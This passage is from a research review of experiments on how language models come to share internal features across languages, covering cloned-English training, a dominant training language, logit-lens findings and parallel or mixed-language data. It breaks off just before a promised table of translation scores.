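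A much smaller experiment shows how two languages can use the same parts of a network without representing concepts in the same way. Riemenschneider and Frank (2026), in *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry*, trained a one-layer network to add numbers in two languages with separate tokens. The numbers ran from 0 to 112 and then started again at 0, like hours on a clock. About eight of the network's 128 dimensions were enough to hold the answers in either language. The two languages used nearly the same eight, with an overlap of 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.21 for randomly chosen directions. When the researchers removed one language's directions, the network could hardly add in the other.

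Yet the same answer pointed in unrelated directions in the two languages, with an average similarity of 0.015. Addition doesn't determine which number in one language matches which in the other. If we double every number, 3 + 4 = 7 becomes 6 + 8 = 14, which is also correct, so the network could match 7 with 14 without making mistakes. When it also had to pick the larger of two numbers, only one matching worked, and the similarity rose to 0.84. With addition alone, the languages had shared the eight dimensions even though there was room for separate ones, so this kind of sharing doesn't require limited capacity. But the directions for the numbers didn't match, so the languages weren't sharing features as defined here. The result is closer to the rotated maps that Zhou and colleagues found in separately trained models.

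This kind of ambiguity probably didn't keep the copies of English apart, because words like "the" and "violin" occur in such different contexts that only one matching between the copies makes sense. But a network can fail to learn a matching even when the data determine it. After training on both arithmetic tasks, Riemenschneider and Frank's network gave the right answer only 12.5% of the time when they read its result through the other language's tokens.

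### Thresholds at six to eight copies

In the eight-copy experiments, the researchers also tried to get the models to share features across copies. The most obvious method was to add translations, each a passage in one copy followed by the same passage in another. The models learned to translate almost perfectly in every case, but with few copies, adding translations did not reduce the penalty. A model can learn which tokens correspond across copies and still use separate features when it predicts ordinary text.

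Translations helped only when there were many copies and translations made up a large share of the training text. Weight decay lowered the number of copies required. The table gives the results for the 14.7-million-parameter model.

| Copies | Without weight decay | With strong weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | No clear benefit from translations | No clear benefit from translations |
| 6 | No clear benefit from translations | Benefit when translations are 75% of the training sequences |
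| 8 | Benefit when translations are at least 50% | Larger benefit from the same share |

The third method was a contrastive objective, an extra training goal that rewards the model for having similar middle-layer states for a passage and its translation, and different states for unrelated passages. With two copies, it did not help when 32 pairs of passages were compared at a time, but it removed about 43% of the penalty with 512 pairs. It removed more of the penalty as the number of copies grew.

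It makes sense that more copies would help, because eight separate sets of rules take up four times as much room as two, so merging them saves more. Weight decay further penalises each extra set. This part of the evidence does favour the compression explanation. The pressure to save room seems to matter when there are many languages and something else, such as translations, indicates how they correspond.

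The exact thresholds probably depend on the training method. Schäfer and colleagues' model benefited from having ten equally common copies, even without translations. Its token efficiency was about 1.7, far below the 10 that perfect sharing would have given. Its learning rate started 30 times higher than in the eight-copy experiments, and it was trained on less than a hundredth as much text. With so little text for each copy, even partial sharing helps.

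The researchers tested the contrastive objective at only one size and trained most versions of their models just once, so chance could have shifted a threshold by a copy or more. We also can't tell where the thresholds would be in a model like Claude. It learns many more than eight languages, but translations make up far less than half of ordinary web text. Natural text also has links between languages that the clones lacked, such as names, but real languages differ in grammar and in how they divide up meanings, which should make them harder to merge than exact copies.

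### When a model leaves things out

Like the toy networks, a language model can leave out information when its capacity is limited. The researchers showed this with 15,000 invented people, whose birthplaces, employers and other details appeared in two formats, short biographies and questions with answers. The formats stand in for two languages because both express the same facts.

A model with 35 million parameters trained only on biographies completed 83.8% of the facts in a biography. When it was trained on both biographies and questions, this fell to 18.8%, although it answered nearly all the questions correctly. Most of its capacity went to the questions, which were the easier format. If the model had coped with its limited capacity by storing each fact once for both formats, the figure should have stayed near 84%. These results are averages over three training runs, so they are more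 reliable than most of the results on copies.

Giving each format its own tokens raised the figure for biographies from 18.8% to 51.5%. This is surprising, because shared tokens should make it easier for the model to recognise that both formats contain the same facts. Here, shared tokens seem to have let the question format crowd out the biography format.

Limited capacity is therefore not enough to produce sharing. Something must also make the shared solution easy to reach in training. If that second factor is what grows with model size, compression explains little of the increase in shared features in larger Claude models.

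### English and Chinese

The researchers also trained models of 87 million to 620 million parameters on English and Chinese Wikipedia. They trained one version of each model with an ordinary multilingual vocabulary and another with a separate vocabulary for each language, so that even a numeral had different tokens in English and Chinese. The two versions made almost equally good predictions, and the small difference shrank quickly during training. The researchers took this as preliminary evidence that small models keep the languages almost completely apart early in training.

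The comparison doesn't support so strong a conclusion. Models with separate vocabularies can still share features across languages, as K and colleagues' results with Fake-English and Russian show. English and Chinese also have few tokens in common, so separating their vocabularies changes little. The experiment shows that shared tokens were of little use to these models, but both versions could have shared few features or many.

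Models trained only on English had a lower error on English than models trained on the mix after the same number of steps, which is a better sign of separation. But if half of the mixed text was English, the English-only models had also seen twice as much English. All the models were trained briefly, the largest on only about 2.5 tokens per parameter. The researchers make no claim about larger models trained on enough text.

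Some evidence suggests that the separation fades with size. *PreAlign* (2024) tested whether models could use knowledge from one language in another after ordinary training on both. The smallest model did hardly better than chance, and performance improved with the number of parameters. Larger models are better at most tasks, so part of the improvement may have nothing to do with sharing. But if limited capacity forced small models to share features, the smallest one should have done well on this test.

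## Experiments and measurements on a dominant training language

Most of the duplicated languages described so far had equal amounts of text, so those experiments couldn't test dominant-language anchoring. Real models usually learn mainly from English, which also seems to have a special role in their internal representations.

### English words in the middle layers

Anchoring is appealing largely because of what researchers see when they convert a model's intermediate states into words. In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) studied Llama 2, a family of Meta models whose training text was 89.7% English, 0.17% German and 0.13% Chinese. They used the logit lens, which Lim and colleagues later applied to Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5. Each prompt had one obvious next word. For example, one prompt listed French words with their Chinese translations and stopped just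 before the translation of "fleur" (flower).

In the first half of the layers, neither the Chinese word nor "flower" had any noticeable probability. Around the middle, "flower" rose sharply, and the Chinese word overtook it only near the end. The pattern was much the same at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. All three models learned from the same two-trillion-token collection, so the comparison by size is fairly clean. It gives no sign that larger models rely more or less on English. Lim and colleagues found that larger models leaned less towards English, but the larger Gemma 2 models had also learned from more text, which might explain the difference.

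Wendler and colleagues doubt that Llama 2 literally translates into English and back. They measured how closely the model's state lines up with its output words in general. In the 70-billion-parameter model, this alignment stayed at around 20% of the value for a typical word until layer 70, then rose to about 30% as Chinese replaced English. The logit lens therefore doesn't show most of a middle-layer state. They think the model works with concepts, which lie closer to English words than to Chinese ones.

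*Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) provides evidence for this view. When Llama 3 8B translated the German for "the red apple" into French, its middle layers favoured the English word "apple" over "red". French, unlike English, puts the noun first in this phrase, so these layers already reflected French word order while the closest words were still English.

Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) argue in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* for a stronger role for English. They had four models write sentences in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin, and checked whether the English equivalent of each word appeared in the intermediate layers. It often did for nouns and verbs. In Mandarin, the English equivalent appeared for 71% of words in Gemma 2 27B, 69% in Mixtral 8x22B, 55% in Llama 3.1 70B and 41% in Aya 23 35B.

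Schut and colleagues suggest that smaller models may use English more because they have less room for separate representations, but the figures don't fit this well. Aya used English least, although it has half as many parameters as Llama. Mixtral has more parameters than Llama in total, though it uses fewer of them on each token. The mix of training languages fits the figures better, since Aya's training data covered 23 languages and Gemma 2's was mainly English.

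They also tried to steer the models towards a topic by adding a direction to their internal states. Directions calculated from English sentences worked best, even when the models were writing in another language. Schut and colleagues take this as evidence against a universal representation. But the same result could arise if all the languages shared a direction for the topic and English sentences gave a cleaner estimate of it. The directions for the same topic were in fact fairly similar across languages.

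### Why an English default is weak evidence for anchoring

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the shared features that promote words for largeness have stronger direct links to "large" and "big" than to the equivalent words in other languages. French and Chinese answers depend more than English answers do on extra features that promote a specific word in one language. English is therefore the model's default output language, even though much of the earlier processing is shared across languages.

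All three explanations predict an English default in a model trained mostly on English, so the default doesn't show how the shared features arose. If 90% of the training text is English, a shared feature for largeness will be followed by an English word nine times out of ten. Training therefore links the feature strongly to "large", wherever the feature came from, and other features correct the output in the remaining cases.

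*Separating Syntax from Language* includes mGPT, a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on a balanced collection of text with no dominant language. The logit lens found an English signal in the inner layers of Llama 3 8B and Aya Expanse 8B, but not in those of mGPT. The models differ in size, so the comparison is imperfect, but the result fits the idea that the English default comes from the training mix. In all three models, copying internal states from one translation into another switched the output language at an earlier layer than the content, so this order doesn't seem to require an English default.

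Researchers also don't know how well they can measure a model's default language. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (2026) compared two estimates of the language a model works in, one based on its internal states and the other on the words the logit lens decodes from those states. The two often picked different languages. In OLMo and Apertus, two open model families with published checkpoints, agreement stayed low from about 210 billion training tokens to 4 trillion. Conclusions that depend on the logit lens alone, including those about model size, could therefore change with another method.

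### A dominant copy of English

Training experiments can test anchoring more directly. Schäfer and colleagues trained models on two copies of English and varied how much of the text was in each. Their standard model had 85 million parameters and was trained on 1.2 billion tokens of books.

They measured prediction quality as perplexity, the number of equally likely tokens that would leave the model just as uncertain. To calculate token efficiency, they trained single-language models on different amounts of text, fitted a curve to the results, and used it to estimate how much single-language text would give the same perplexity as the multilingual training.

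With a 90/10 split, the rarer copy had 120 million tokens and a perplexity of 32.8. A single-language model would need about 250 million tokens to reach the same perplexity, so the token efficiency was 2.08. With equal copies, the efficiency was 0.89. The table shows these results and those for ten copies.

| Training text | Tokens of the copy measured | Tokens of other copies | Perplexity | Token efficiency |
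|---|---|---|---|---|
| One copy, small sample | 120 million | None | 48.4 | 1 |
| Two equal copies | 600 million | 600 million | 26.1 | 0.89 |
| Two copies, 90/10 (rarer copy) | 120 million | 1,080 million | 32.8 | 2.08 |
| Ten equal copies | 120 million | 1,080 million | 35.7 | 1.67 |
| Ten copies, one with half the text (a rarer copy) | 67 million | 1,133 million | 33.4 | 3.56 |

The jump from 0.89 to 2.08 overstates the effect of dominance, because the rarer copy in the 90/10 split also has far more text in another language to learn from. Ten equal copies make a fairer comparison. The copy measured still has 120 million tokens of its own and 1,080 million tokens of other text, but the other text is spread over nine copies instead of one. Perplexity fell from 48.4 to 35.7 with ten equal copies and to 32.8 with all the other text in one copy, so dominance helped, but most of the gain didn't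 depend on it. Having ten copies may also increase the pressure on the model to save room, so this comparison could understate the effect of dominance.

In the last row, one of the ten copies had half the text, and the total amount of training was unchanged. The other nine copies reached a lower perplexity with 67 million tokens each than they had with 120 million each in the equal mixture. The dominant copy also improved, as expected with five times as much text.

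Even so, the models were far from sharing everything. Full sharing would have given the rarer copy in the 90/10 split a token efficiency of 10. The 1,080 million tokens of the dominant copy helped the model learn the rarer copy about as much as 130 million more tokens of that copy would have, which is 12% as many.

### Signs that the copies share machinery

Something other than shared representations could have improved the predictions, so Schäfer and colleagues also examined the models' internals. They compared the vectors representing the two versions of a word at the model's input, using a similarity scale where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. The average similarity was only 0.02 after balanced training, but 0.28 with a dominant copy. (The text gives the second figure for a 90/10 split, and an appendix gives it for 95/5.) The two versions of a frequent word became more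 similar to each other than those of a rare word.

They also compared the gradients, meaning the changes to the parameters that would improve predictions on a given passage. For the same passage in both copies, the average similarity between the two gradients was 0.07 in the balanced model and 0.53 in the 90/10 model. So in the 90/10 model, parameter changes that improved predictions in one copy tended to improve them in the other. When the researchers trained the models further on language-understanding tasks in the first copy only, the models with a more dominant first copy also did better on the tasks in the second.

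The states in the middle layers differed less. At layer 6 of 12, the similarity between the two copies was 0.83 in the balanced model and 0.96 in the 90/10 model. At layer 10, it was 0.46 and 0.90. Without a baseline for unrelated sentences, it is hard to know how much of the 0.83 reflects shared meaning. Still, the balanced model may have shared more than its poor token efficiency suggests.

The effect seems to depend on layers that both copies share. Schäfer and colleagues repeated the experiment with word2vec, an older method that learns a list of numbers for each word but has no further layers that the copies share. In word2vec, imbalance did not make the two versions of a word more similar.

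This fits anchoring well. In the capacity experiments, equal copies probably stayed apart because neither could easily switch to the other's rules. But if one copy is far ahead, moving the rarer copy's words into the right positions improves predictions immediately.

### Taking turns at being dominant

To separate the effect of dominance from that of the total amount of text, Schäfer and colleagues gave both copies the same total but changed the split halfway through training. The first copy made up 90% of the text in the first half and 10% in the second.

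With 1.2 billion tokens, the second copy did better than in balanced training and the first did slightly worse. That could be because the model had seen more of the second copy recently. With twice as much text, both copies did better than in balanced training, with perplexities of 22.8 and 20.4 compared with 23.3 for each. Recency can't easily explain the first copy's improvement, so this is good evidence that having a dominant language at each point in training can matter even when the totals are equal.

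Giving one copy a head start was not enough. When the model trained only on the first copy in the first half and only on the second in the second half, it forgot the first almost completely. The second had a token efficiency of 0.47, worse than if the model had never trained on the first. Schäfer and colleagues suggest the lower learning rate late in training may be partly responsible. Anchoring seems to require some text in both languages throughout training.

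### Whether dominance matters more in larger models

Anchoring can explain why larger models share more only if its effect grows with size. Schäfer and colleagues compared models with 11, 85 and 303 million parameters. A 90/10 split helped the rarer copy more in the smallest and largest models than in the middle one. They suggest that limited capacity encouraged sharing in the smallest model and better generalization encouraged it in the largest.

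Their summary, that larger models gain more from imbalance, therefore describes only the upper part of the range. Three sizes are too few to establish a curve with a dip in the middle. But the result for the largest model is still impressive, because both copies did better with a 90/10 split than with an equal one, even though the rarer copy had only a fifth as much text as in balanced training.

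When trained longer, on 4.8 billion tokens, the standard model also predicted both copies better under the 90/10 split. Larger models usually train on more text, so either their size or their longer training could strengthen anchoring in practice, at least between languages as similar as these copies.

### English and French

The case for anchoring is much weaker with real languages. Schäfer and colleagues repeated the experiments with English and French books, first with a separate vocabulary for each language and then with shared tokens for entries that appeared in both. The table compares the results with those for clones. For the equal split, it gives the token efficiency for French or one of the clones.

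| Languages | Token efficiency, 50/50 | Token efficiency of the rarer language, 90/10 | Gradient similarity, 50/50 | Gradient similarity, 90/10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of English | 0.89 | 2.08 | 0.07 | 0.53 |
| English and French, separate tokens | 0.82 | 1.05 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| English and French, shared tokens | 0.88 | 1.27 | 0.17 | 0.14 |

Training on English still improved the model's French when French was rare, but only a little. As with the clones, part of the gain probably comes from having nine times as much English as French to learn from. The gradients provide no evidence that the dominance of English made the model share more between the two languages. Shared tokens raised gradient similarity far more than imbalance did, and imbalance hardly changed the similarity of the models' internal states on translated sentences.

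The benefit also faded with longer training. The token efficiency of French in the 90/10 split eventually fell below 1, close to its value in the equal split. With clones, it had risen to more than 3 when the training text doubled. Predictions in both English and French were worse when the dominant language changed halfway through training than when training was balanced. If anchoring gave a lasting advantage, the benefit should not disappear as the model sees more text, so these runs are evidence against anchoring as a general explanation.

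Larger models benefited more from combining the two languages. With shared tokens, the token efficiency of the rarer language almost doubled as the models grew. Token efficiency also improved with size when the two languages were split equally. This is some of the most relevant evidence on anchoring, since it suggests that transfer can grow with size without a dominant language.

This evidence isn't conclusive, though. In the equal split, token efficiency could rise towards 1 just because the languages interfere less, as with the transfer scores in *ATLAS*. The largest model was also very small by current standards. Schäfer and colleagues point out that small models rely heavily on surface patterns, which clones share and real languages don't, so anchoring could still matter for the more abstract features of a larger model.

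### Shared features without English

While Schäfer and colleagues focused on predictions, Harrasse and colleagues studied features. Their 12-layer models had about 178 million parameters and were each trained on around 3.6 billion tokens. English made up between 90% and 20% of the training data, depending on the mixture, and the other four languages split the rest equally, so no language was dominant in the 20% mixture.

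Their score for how evenly a feature is active across the five languages starts from A_l, the number of text samples in language l that activate it:

p_l = A_l / Σ A_k

score = −Σ p_l log p_l / log 5

where both sums run over the five languages. The score is the entropy of the feature's activity, a standard measure of how spread out a distribution is, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A feature that is active only in French scores 0, and one that is equally active in all five languages scores 1. If half its samples are English and half French, the score is log 2 / log 5, or about 0.43. To get a figure for each layer, the researchers weighted the features by how often they were active.

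The scores peaked in the middle layers in every mixture, and even in the model trained without English. Harrasse and colleagues conclude that the middle layers share features across languages because of the architecture rather than because of English dominance.

A high score alone doesn't establish cross-lingual sharing as defined here, because a feature that responds to commas would score close to 1 without representing any concept. Harrasse and colleagues therefore also traced which features led to particular answers. For prompts about the four seasons, groups of features in the middle layers served all five languages, even in the 20% mixture. For prepositions, the features were mostly specific to one language.

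One of these examples suggests that too much English can prevent sharing. In most languages, a group of features for men and women helped the models give the opposite of "men". In Arabic, this group was missing from the 90% English model but present in the 50% model. Forcing it on restored the right answer. The group was probably missing because the 90% model was trained on only about 90 million tokens of Arabic, compared with about 440 million for the 50% model. A dominant language can provide features for other languages to connect to, but it also leaves less text in those languages for learning the connections.

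Another result seems to favour anchoring, but it isn't clear what its figures measure. Harrasse and colleagues report that the overlap between features specific to other languages and features specific to English rose from 77% to 84% as the English share grew from 20% to 90%. They define a feature as specific to a language if at least half of the samples that activate it are in that language. Under this definition, a feature could be specific to two languages only if its samples were split exactly in half between them, so overlaps of around 80% are hardly possible.

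The main result is strong evidence that languages can share features without a dominant training language. It is much weaker evidence about how sharing changes with model size, because all the 12-layer models had the same number of parameters and the smaller 4-layer models were trained on different text. A dominant language could still make sharing increase faster as models grow, even if sharing can begin without one.

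### Reconciling the two sets of experiments

Schäfer and colleagues found little benefit from combining two equal copies of a language, while Harrasse and colleagues found shared representations in the middle layers with an equal mixture of five real languages. These results are easier to reconcile than they look, partly because the real languages had something the copies lacked.

Harrasse and colleagues used one vocabulary for all five languages, so names, numerals and punctuation could have the same tokens in several of them, unlike in the cloned languages. When Schäfer and colleagues let two equally common clones share even a small part of their vocabulary, predictions improved considerably. Shared tokens may therefore give the model a starting point for connecting real languages, somewhat as a dominant copy does for clones.

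The two groups also measured different things. Token efficiency rises above 1 only if text in one language reduces the amount of text needed in another. The entropy score can be high even if the model needed a lot of training to learn each language's link to a shared feature. The balanced clone model had a token efficiency below 1 but fairly similar states in its middle layers, so it might have scored well on a measure of shared features. Harrasse and colleagues trained no single-language models, so it is unknown whether text in any of their five languages reduced the amount needed in the others.

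*Alignment without Transfer* (2026) examines this gap between similar representations and useful transfer by comparing 39 models trained on one or two languages, with vocabularies designed for 2, 5, 20 or 419 languages. The bilingual models pair English with German, French, Arabic or Chinese. The vocabulary affected how the models represented the languages, and greater similarity did not always come with better transfer. Two studies that use different vocabularies and measures can therefore reach different conclusions about dominance and both be correct.

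### Changing the dominant language

If anchoring is a general process, it should work with languages other than English. *Language Exposure Matters* (2026) tested this with small models trained on English, Dutch and Chinese. It gave each language in turn the largest share of the text, then compared average performance across all three languages with the average after training on an equal mixture.

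The equal mixture scored 46.23. An 80% share for English raised the average to 46.51, and a 60% share for Chinese raised it to 46.33, but larger shares of Chinese lowered it. At 90%, only Dutch gave a better average than the equal mixture. Every language improved the average at one or more dominant shares, as anchoring would predict. But the gains are tiny, and because the researchers tried several shares for each language, the best one could have beaten the equal mixture by chance. The scores measure performance, which can improve without any change in shared features.

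Models trained only on a language with little text can develop an internal structure similar to an English model's, even though anchoring is supposed to matter most for such languages. Zhou and colleagues compared a model trained only on English with models trained only on Tagalog, Swahili, Northern Uzbek or Amharic. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models' internal states were 0.39 to 0.58 more similar on translations than on shuffled sentences, about the same gap as for languages with plentiful text. Anchoring can't explain this similarity because the models were trained separately, but it may still help explain why languages in a single model use the same directions.

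There is evidence that other languages also influence how models represent English. Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (*Double Trouble*, 2026) trained 40 models with 310 million parameters each, some on English alone and others on English plus one of eight other languages. They rotated the models' internal spaces to match as closely as possible on 3,000 common English words. Then they checked where 1,000 other English concepts lay between pairs of opposites, such as "wedding dress" between red and white.

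Adding a second language moved the English concepts by more than the usual difference between two English-only models with different random starting values. This held when the bilingual and English-only models had seen the same amount of English. The shift was largest in the middle layers, and the same concept could move towards either end of a contrast, depending on the second language.

If other languages simply attached to finished English features, we would expect English concepts to stay roughly where they were. But the bilingual models were trained on equal amounts of both languages, so English wasn't dominant. In a model trained on 90% English text, the other languages might shift English concepts much less, and anchoring could come closer to attaching other languages to existing English features.

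## Experiments on what the training data reveal about language

How much a model shares across languages can depend on whether one language dominates the training text and on how useful it is to treat the languages differently when predicting that text. Identifying a text's language helps a model predict it, but a model that relies heavily on this cue may learn the same fact separately in each language. This would limit the sharing that the generalization explanation predicts.

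### Facts in two invented languages

In *Beyond the Rosetta Stone*, Blum, Filippova and colleagues (2025) tested this idea with models of about 2 million parameters, small enough to train many on slightly different data. They invented births and deaths, each with a person, a city and a year, and expressed them in two artificial languages. Each language was a set of sentence templates made of random tokens, usually with five templates for each kind of fact. The languages shared only the tokens for names, cities and years.

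The training data stated some facts, called parallel facts, in both languages. The rest appeared in only one language, and the researchers held back at least one of that language's templates for testing. They could then ask for a person's birthplace either in an unfamiliar template of the same language or in the other language. They varied the share of parallel facts from 0% to 30% while keeping the amount of training text the same.

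The models recalled over 99% of facts in the language they had learned them in, but between 40% and 100% in the other language. Transfer between languages improved with more parallel facts, although some occurred without any.

### The unification score

To see what distinguished the successful models, Blum and colleagues compared their internal states just before the answer. They defined a language unification score:

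score = average of sim(X, Y) / sim(X, X)

X is the set of sentences that state a fact in one language, and Y is the set that state it in the other. Sim is the average similarity between the model's states on two sets of sentences, and the score is averaged over the parallel facts. If different sentences about the same fact have a similarity of 0.8 within a language and 0.6 across languages, the score is 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. A score of 1 would mean that changing the language affects the model's states no more than changing the wording does.

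Across training runs, the score had a correlation of 0.97 with recall in the other language. When the researchers compared gradients instead of internal states, the correlation was 0.94. However, the share of parallel facts also varied between runs and probably raised both the score and recall, so the correlation doesn't prove that similar states cause transfer. An untrained model also scores about 1, because its states don't yet separate the languages, so a high score means little unless the model has learned the facts.

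Early in training, a model with 8% parallel facts went through a phase in which sentences in the same language had more similar states than sentences with the same meaning. This model never reached full transfer, but a model with 30% parallel facts did.

### Informativeness and extractability

Blum and colleagues explain the separation by two properties of the data. One is informativeness, or how much the language of a text helps to predict the answer. For example, Spanish texts mention Spanish cities more often than German texts do.

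Suppose people are born in only two cities, and 90% of those described in one language were born in Madrid, while 90% of those described in the other were born in Berlin. If the two languages have equal amounts of text, a model that has not yet learned about any individual and ignores which language it is reading has an average prediction error of ln 2, or about 0.69. If it uses the language, the error falls to −0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1, or about 0.33. This single cue cuts the error by about half, whereas the model has to learn each person's birthplace separately. Once it knows all the birthplaces, the language no longer helps it predict them, but by then it may already represent the two languages separately.

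Extractability is how easy the language is to recognise. A single letter is enough to identify Greek, but "la casa" means "the house" in both Spanish and Italian, so a model needs more text to tell them apart. If the language is both informative and easy to recognise, the model should learn early to rely on it.

### Making the language less useful as a cue

To test informativeness, the researchers started with data in which less than 10% of the facts were parallel. By chance, some cities and years were more common in one language than in the other. In one version, they added new facts to balance these frequencies. In another, they added the same number of facts to whichever language already mentioned the city or year more often. Recall across languages was worst in the unbalanced version, and balancing the frequencies improved it even with no parallel facts. This is good evidence for informativeness,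 because the two versions differed only in which language stated the extra facts.

One experiment tested extractability by replacing whole-word tokens with single characters, so that the model had to combine several tokens to recognise the language. Transfer was best when both languages were in lowercase. It was worse when one language's templates were in capitals, which made the languages easy to tell apart again. But the capitals also removed the tokens the templates shared, which can help models connect languages in other ways. The experiment doesn't separate these two effects.

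Adding more sentence templates also improved transfer. Blum and colleagues suggest that many templates are harder to sort into two languages. A model trained on more wordings may also get better at recognising a fact in any new wording, whatever the language.

Training on ten times as many facts did not improve transfer between languages, and neither did training for ten times as long. The result for facts counts slightly against the informativeness account, because chance differences between languages should become proportionally smaller as the number of facts grows. It doesn't support the compression explanation either, because more facts should increase the pressure on limited capacity. Changing the strength of weight decay also made little difference. But the models' nearly perfect recall within each language suggests that they had spare capacity, so these experiments were not a strong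 test of compression.

### From invented languages to real ones

Both invented languages use the same token for the answer. In real text, the answer depends on the language ("Athens" is "Αθήνα" in Greek), so a model needs to know the language to write it. Real models share features even though language is always informative in this sense. The theory is more plausible if it concerns how easily a model can keep the language separate from the content. Two cloned copies of English are an extreme case. Every token identifies its copy and the half of the vocabulary that the next token will come from, so it is unsurprising that equal copies tended to stay separate.

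Blum and colleagues also found that four open models with 3 to 7 billion parameters tended to give answers more consistent with their English ones in languages that shared more of their tokens with English, with an average correlation of 0.69. But when the starting language was Japanese or Chinese, token overlap explained almost none of the differences in consistency. They also suggest that a larger vocabulary makes languages easier to tell apart, which could offset some of the benefit of size in larger models that also have larger vocabularies. This can't explain why feature overlap didn't clearly grow with size in Gemma 3, because all the Gemma 3 models have the same vocabulary.

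Facts should be hard to transfer from English to Persian, because the two scripts are easy to tell apart and Persian texts often concern different people and places. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* found little transfer, and it was largely confined to globally famous subjects. However, Persian-related subjects were also far rarer in the English text, and the most frequent of them transferred moderately well. Much of the gap between the two groups of subjects may therefore come from how well the model had learned the facts in English.

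### The same content and translations side by side

"Parallel data" can mean separate texts that cover the same content in two languages, or single texts that contain a passage and its translation. When both languages cover the same content, a text's language is less useful for predicting its content. Side-by-side translations also show the model directly which words correspond.

An experiment by Dufter and Schütze shows how much shared content can matter. Their small BERT had a multilinguality score of 0.70 when it was trained on the same verses in English and the cloned language. When they instead gave it the first half of the New Testament in English and the second half in the cloned language, the score fell to 0.25. It fell to 0.07 when the clone also had its own position lists. The first half is mostly the Gospels and the second mostly Acts and letters, so the language also became a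 clue to the subject matter.

Splitting the text left only half as much for each language, though. The researchers doubled the number of passes through it, but the model still became worse at predicting both its training text and new text. Part of the fall in the score could be because the model learned less well.

Having the same content was not enough either. When Dufter and Schütze reversed the word order of every sentence in the clone, the score was only 0.01, although the model predicted text about as well as before. They think BERT's position lists caused the low score, because the first word of an English sentence now corresponded to the last word of a cloned sentence, whose position varied. Languages can therefore share a lot of structure that a particular model cannot use.

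Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How to Use Parallel Data for Multilingual Pretraining*, kept the content the same and varied only its arrangement. They trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on English documents and their French translations, presenting these to one model as separate documents and to another in pairs. During training on 200 billion tokens, the models' average scores on tests of language understanding never differed by more than 1.64 percentage points, and pairing gave no lasting advantage.

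Pairing taught the model to make better use of a translation when one was available, but made it worse at predicting text in a single language. The researchers therefore switched another model from paired to separate documents after 100 billion tokens and trained it on 20 billion more. It scored 34.0 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100, while a model trained on separate documents throughout scored 19.3. The two models scored almost the same on language understanding, at 47.8% and 47.7%. Training on paired translations thus seems to help with translation much more than with general understanding.

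*On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations* also found that the amount of translated text made little difference to the final alignment of four English–Finnish models. Side-by-side translations made up 0%, 1%, 2% or 5% of their training text, and may have helped alignment develop sooner. The 0% model still took 5% of its text from the same collection of translated sentences, so it may have seen both versions of a sentence separately. The researchers suggest limited capacity as one reason why all the models shared representations, but they trained only one model size, so they couldn't test this.

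### Documents that mix languages

Ordinary web text contains accidental links between languages, such as theses with translated abstracts and forum posts that switch languages. *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026) reports small amounts of translated text even in a training mix not designed to include any.

In *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.35 billion parameters on web text in English and either German, Spanish or French. Removing bilingual documents, about 2% of the total, lowered the average BLEU score for translation from 22.3 to 9.8. Restoring only the translations raised it to 20.2, while restoring only documents that mixed languages without translating raised it to 12.4. Scores on reasoning tests hardly changed.

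The researchers then checked how often the nearest match in the other language was the correct translation. In the middle of the model, training without bilingual documents lowered this rate from 93.7% to 92.5% for sentences, but from 68.7% to 55.1% for individual words. For example, one model trained without them translated "kids" into German as "family". A model can therefore learn to represent the general meaning of sentences similarly across languages without bilingual documents, even if it matches individual words less precisely.

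Mixed documents mattered much more in Wang, Li and colleagues' *Investigating and Scaling up Code-Switching for Multilingual Language Model Pre-Training* (2025). They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 100 times as much English as Chinese. Replacing the documents that contained both languages with single-language ones lowered a measure of alignment between translations from 0.66 to 0.43 and raised perplexity on Chinese Wikipedia from 40.5 to 66.0.

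About half of the Chinese documents contained some English, so this was a far bigger change than removing 2% of the text. It may also have removed certain topics, such as technology, and left the model unprepared for English names in Chinese articles. But adding mixed text also helped. When Wang and colleagues inserted 100 million Chinese tokens into English documents, performance in Chinese improved at least as much as when they added 2 billion tokens of ordinary Chinese text.

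Rooryck, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Feeding BabyLMs Macaroni*, tested whether mixed-language training text has to make sense. They trained small models on 100 million words of English, Dutch and Chinese. Without mixed text, the models correctly matched English and Chinese sentences from 997 candidates 5.5% of the time. Accuracy rose to 61.4% when another language model had translated some words and sentences within the training documents. The benefit lasted through later training on single-language text and extended to words that had never appeared in a foreign context.

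Inserting random foreign words didn't have this effect. Random words should also make the language harder to recognise, so that difficulty alone doesn't seem to be enough to make a model share features across languages. A foreign word helps predict the surrounding text only if its meaning fits, and the generalization explanation implies that the model will learn to connect the languages only when doing so helps prediction.

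Mixed text may matter most for language pairs with few other links, such as English and Chinese, and less for the European languages that Shao and colleagues tested. In experiments by Rooryck and colleagues, models trained without mixed text failed to match sentences only when the languages used different scripts. However, in *Introducing Code-Switched Contexts to Cognitively-Inspired Bilingual Model Training* (2026), mixed text improved sentence alignment more for English and Dutch than for English and Chinese, although it improved word alignment more for English and Chinese.

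### Whether larger models make better use of the same data

Training data can strongly affect how much a model shares features across languages, even if its size doesn't change. Likewise, the single-language models that Zhou and colleagues compared became more similar when trained on more text, even at the same size. Size itself would matter only if a larger model learned something different from the same data.

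Blum and colleagues tested whether model size affects sharing by training models with a tenth and ten times the usual number of parameters, and found no substantial difference. This is evidence against the idea that extra parameters always increase sharing. It is weaker evidence against the generalization explanation, because the invented facts only linked people to cities and years, which left little abstract structure for a larger model to discover.

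In a more realistic test, *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023) studied PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter Google model from 2022. PaLM had learned to translate although nobody had deliberately included translations in its training data. They found that 1.4% of its training passages were bilingual and 0.34% contained at least one translated sentence. In total, the data contained more than 30 million pairs of translated sentences.

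They then trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on the same number of passages, and replaced some kinds of text with others. The table shows BLEU scores for translating French, German, Spanish and Italian into English, with no example translations in the prompt.

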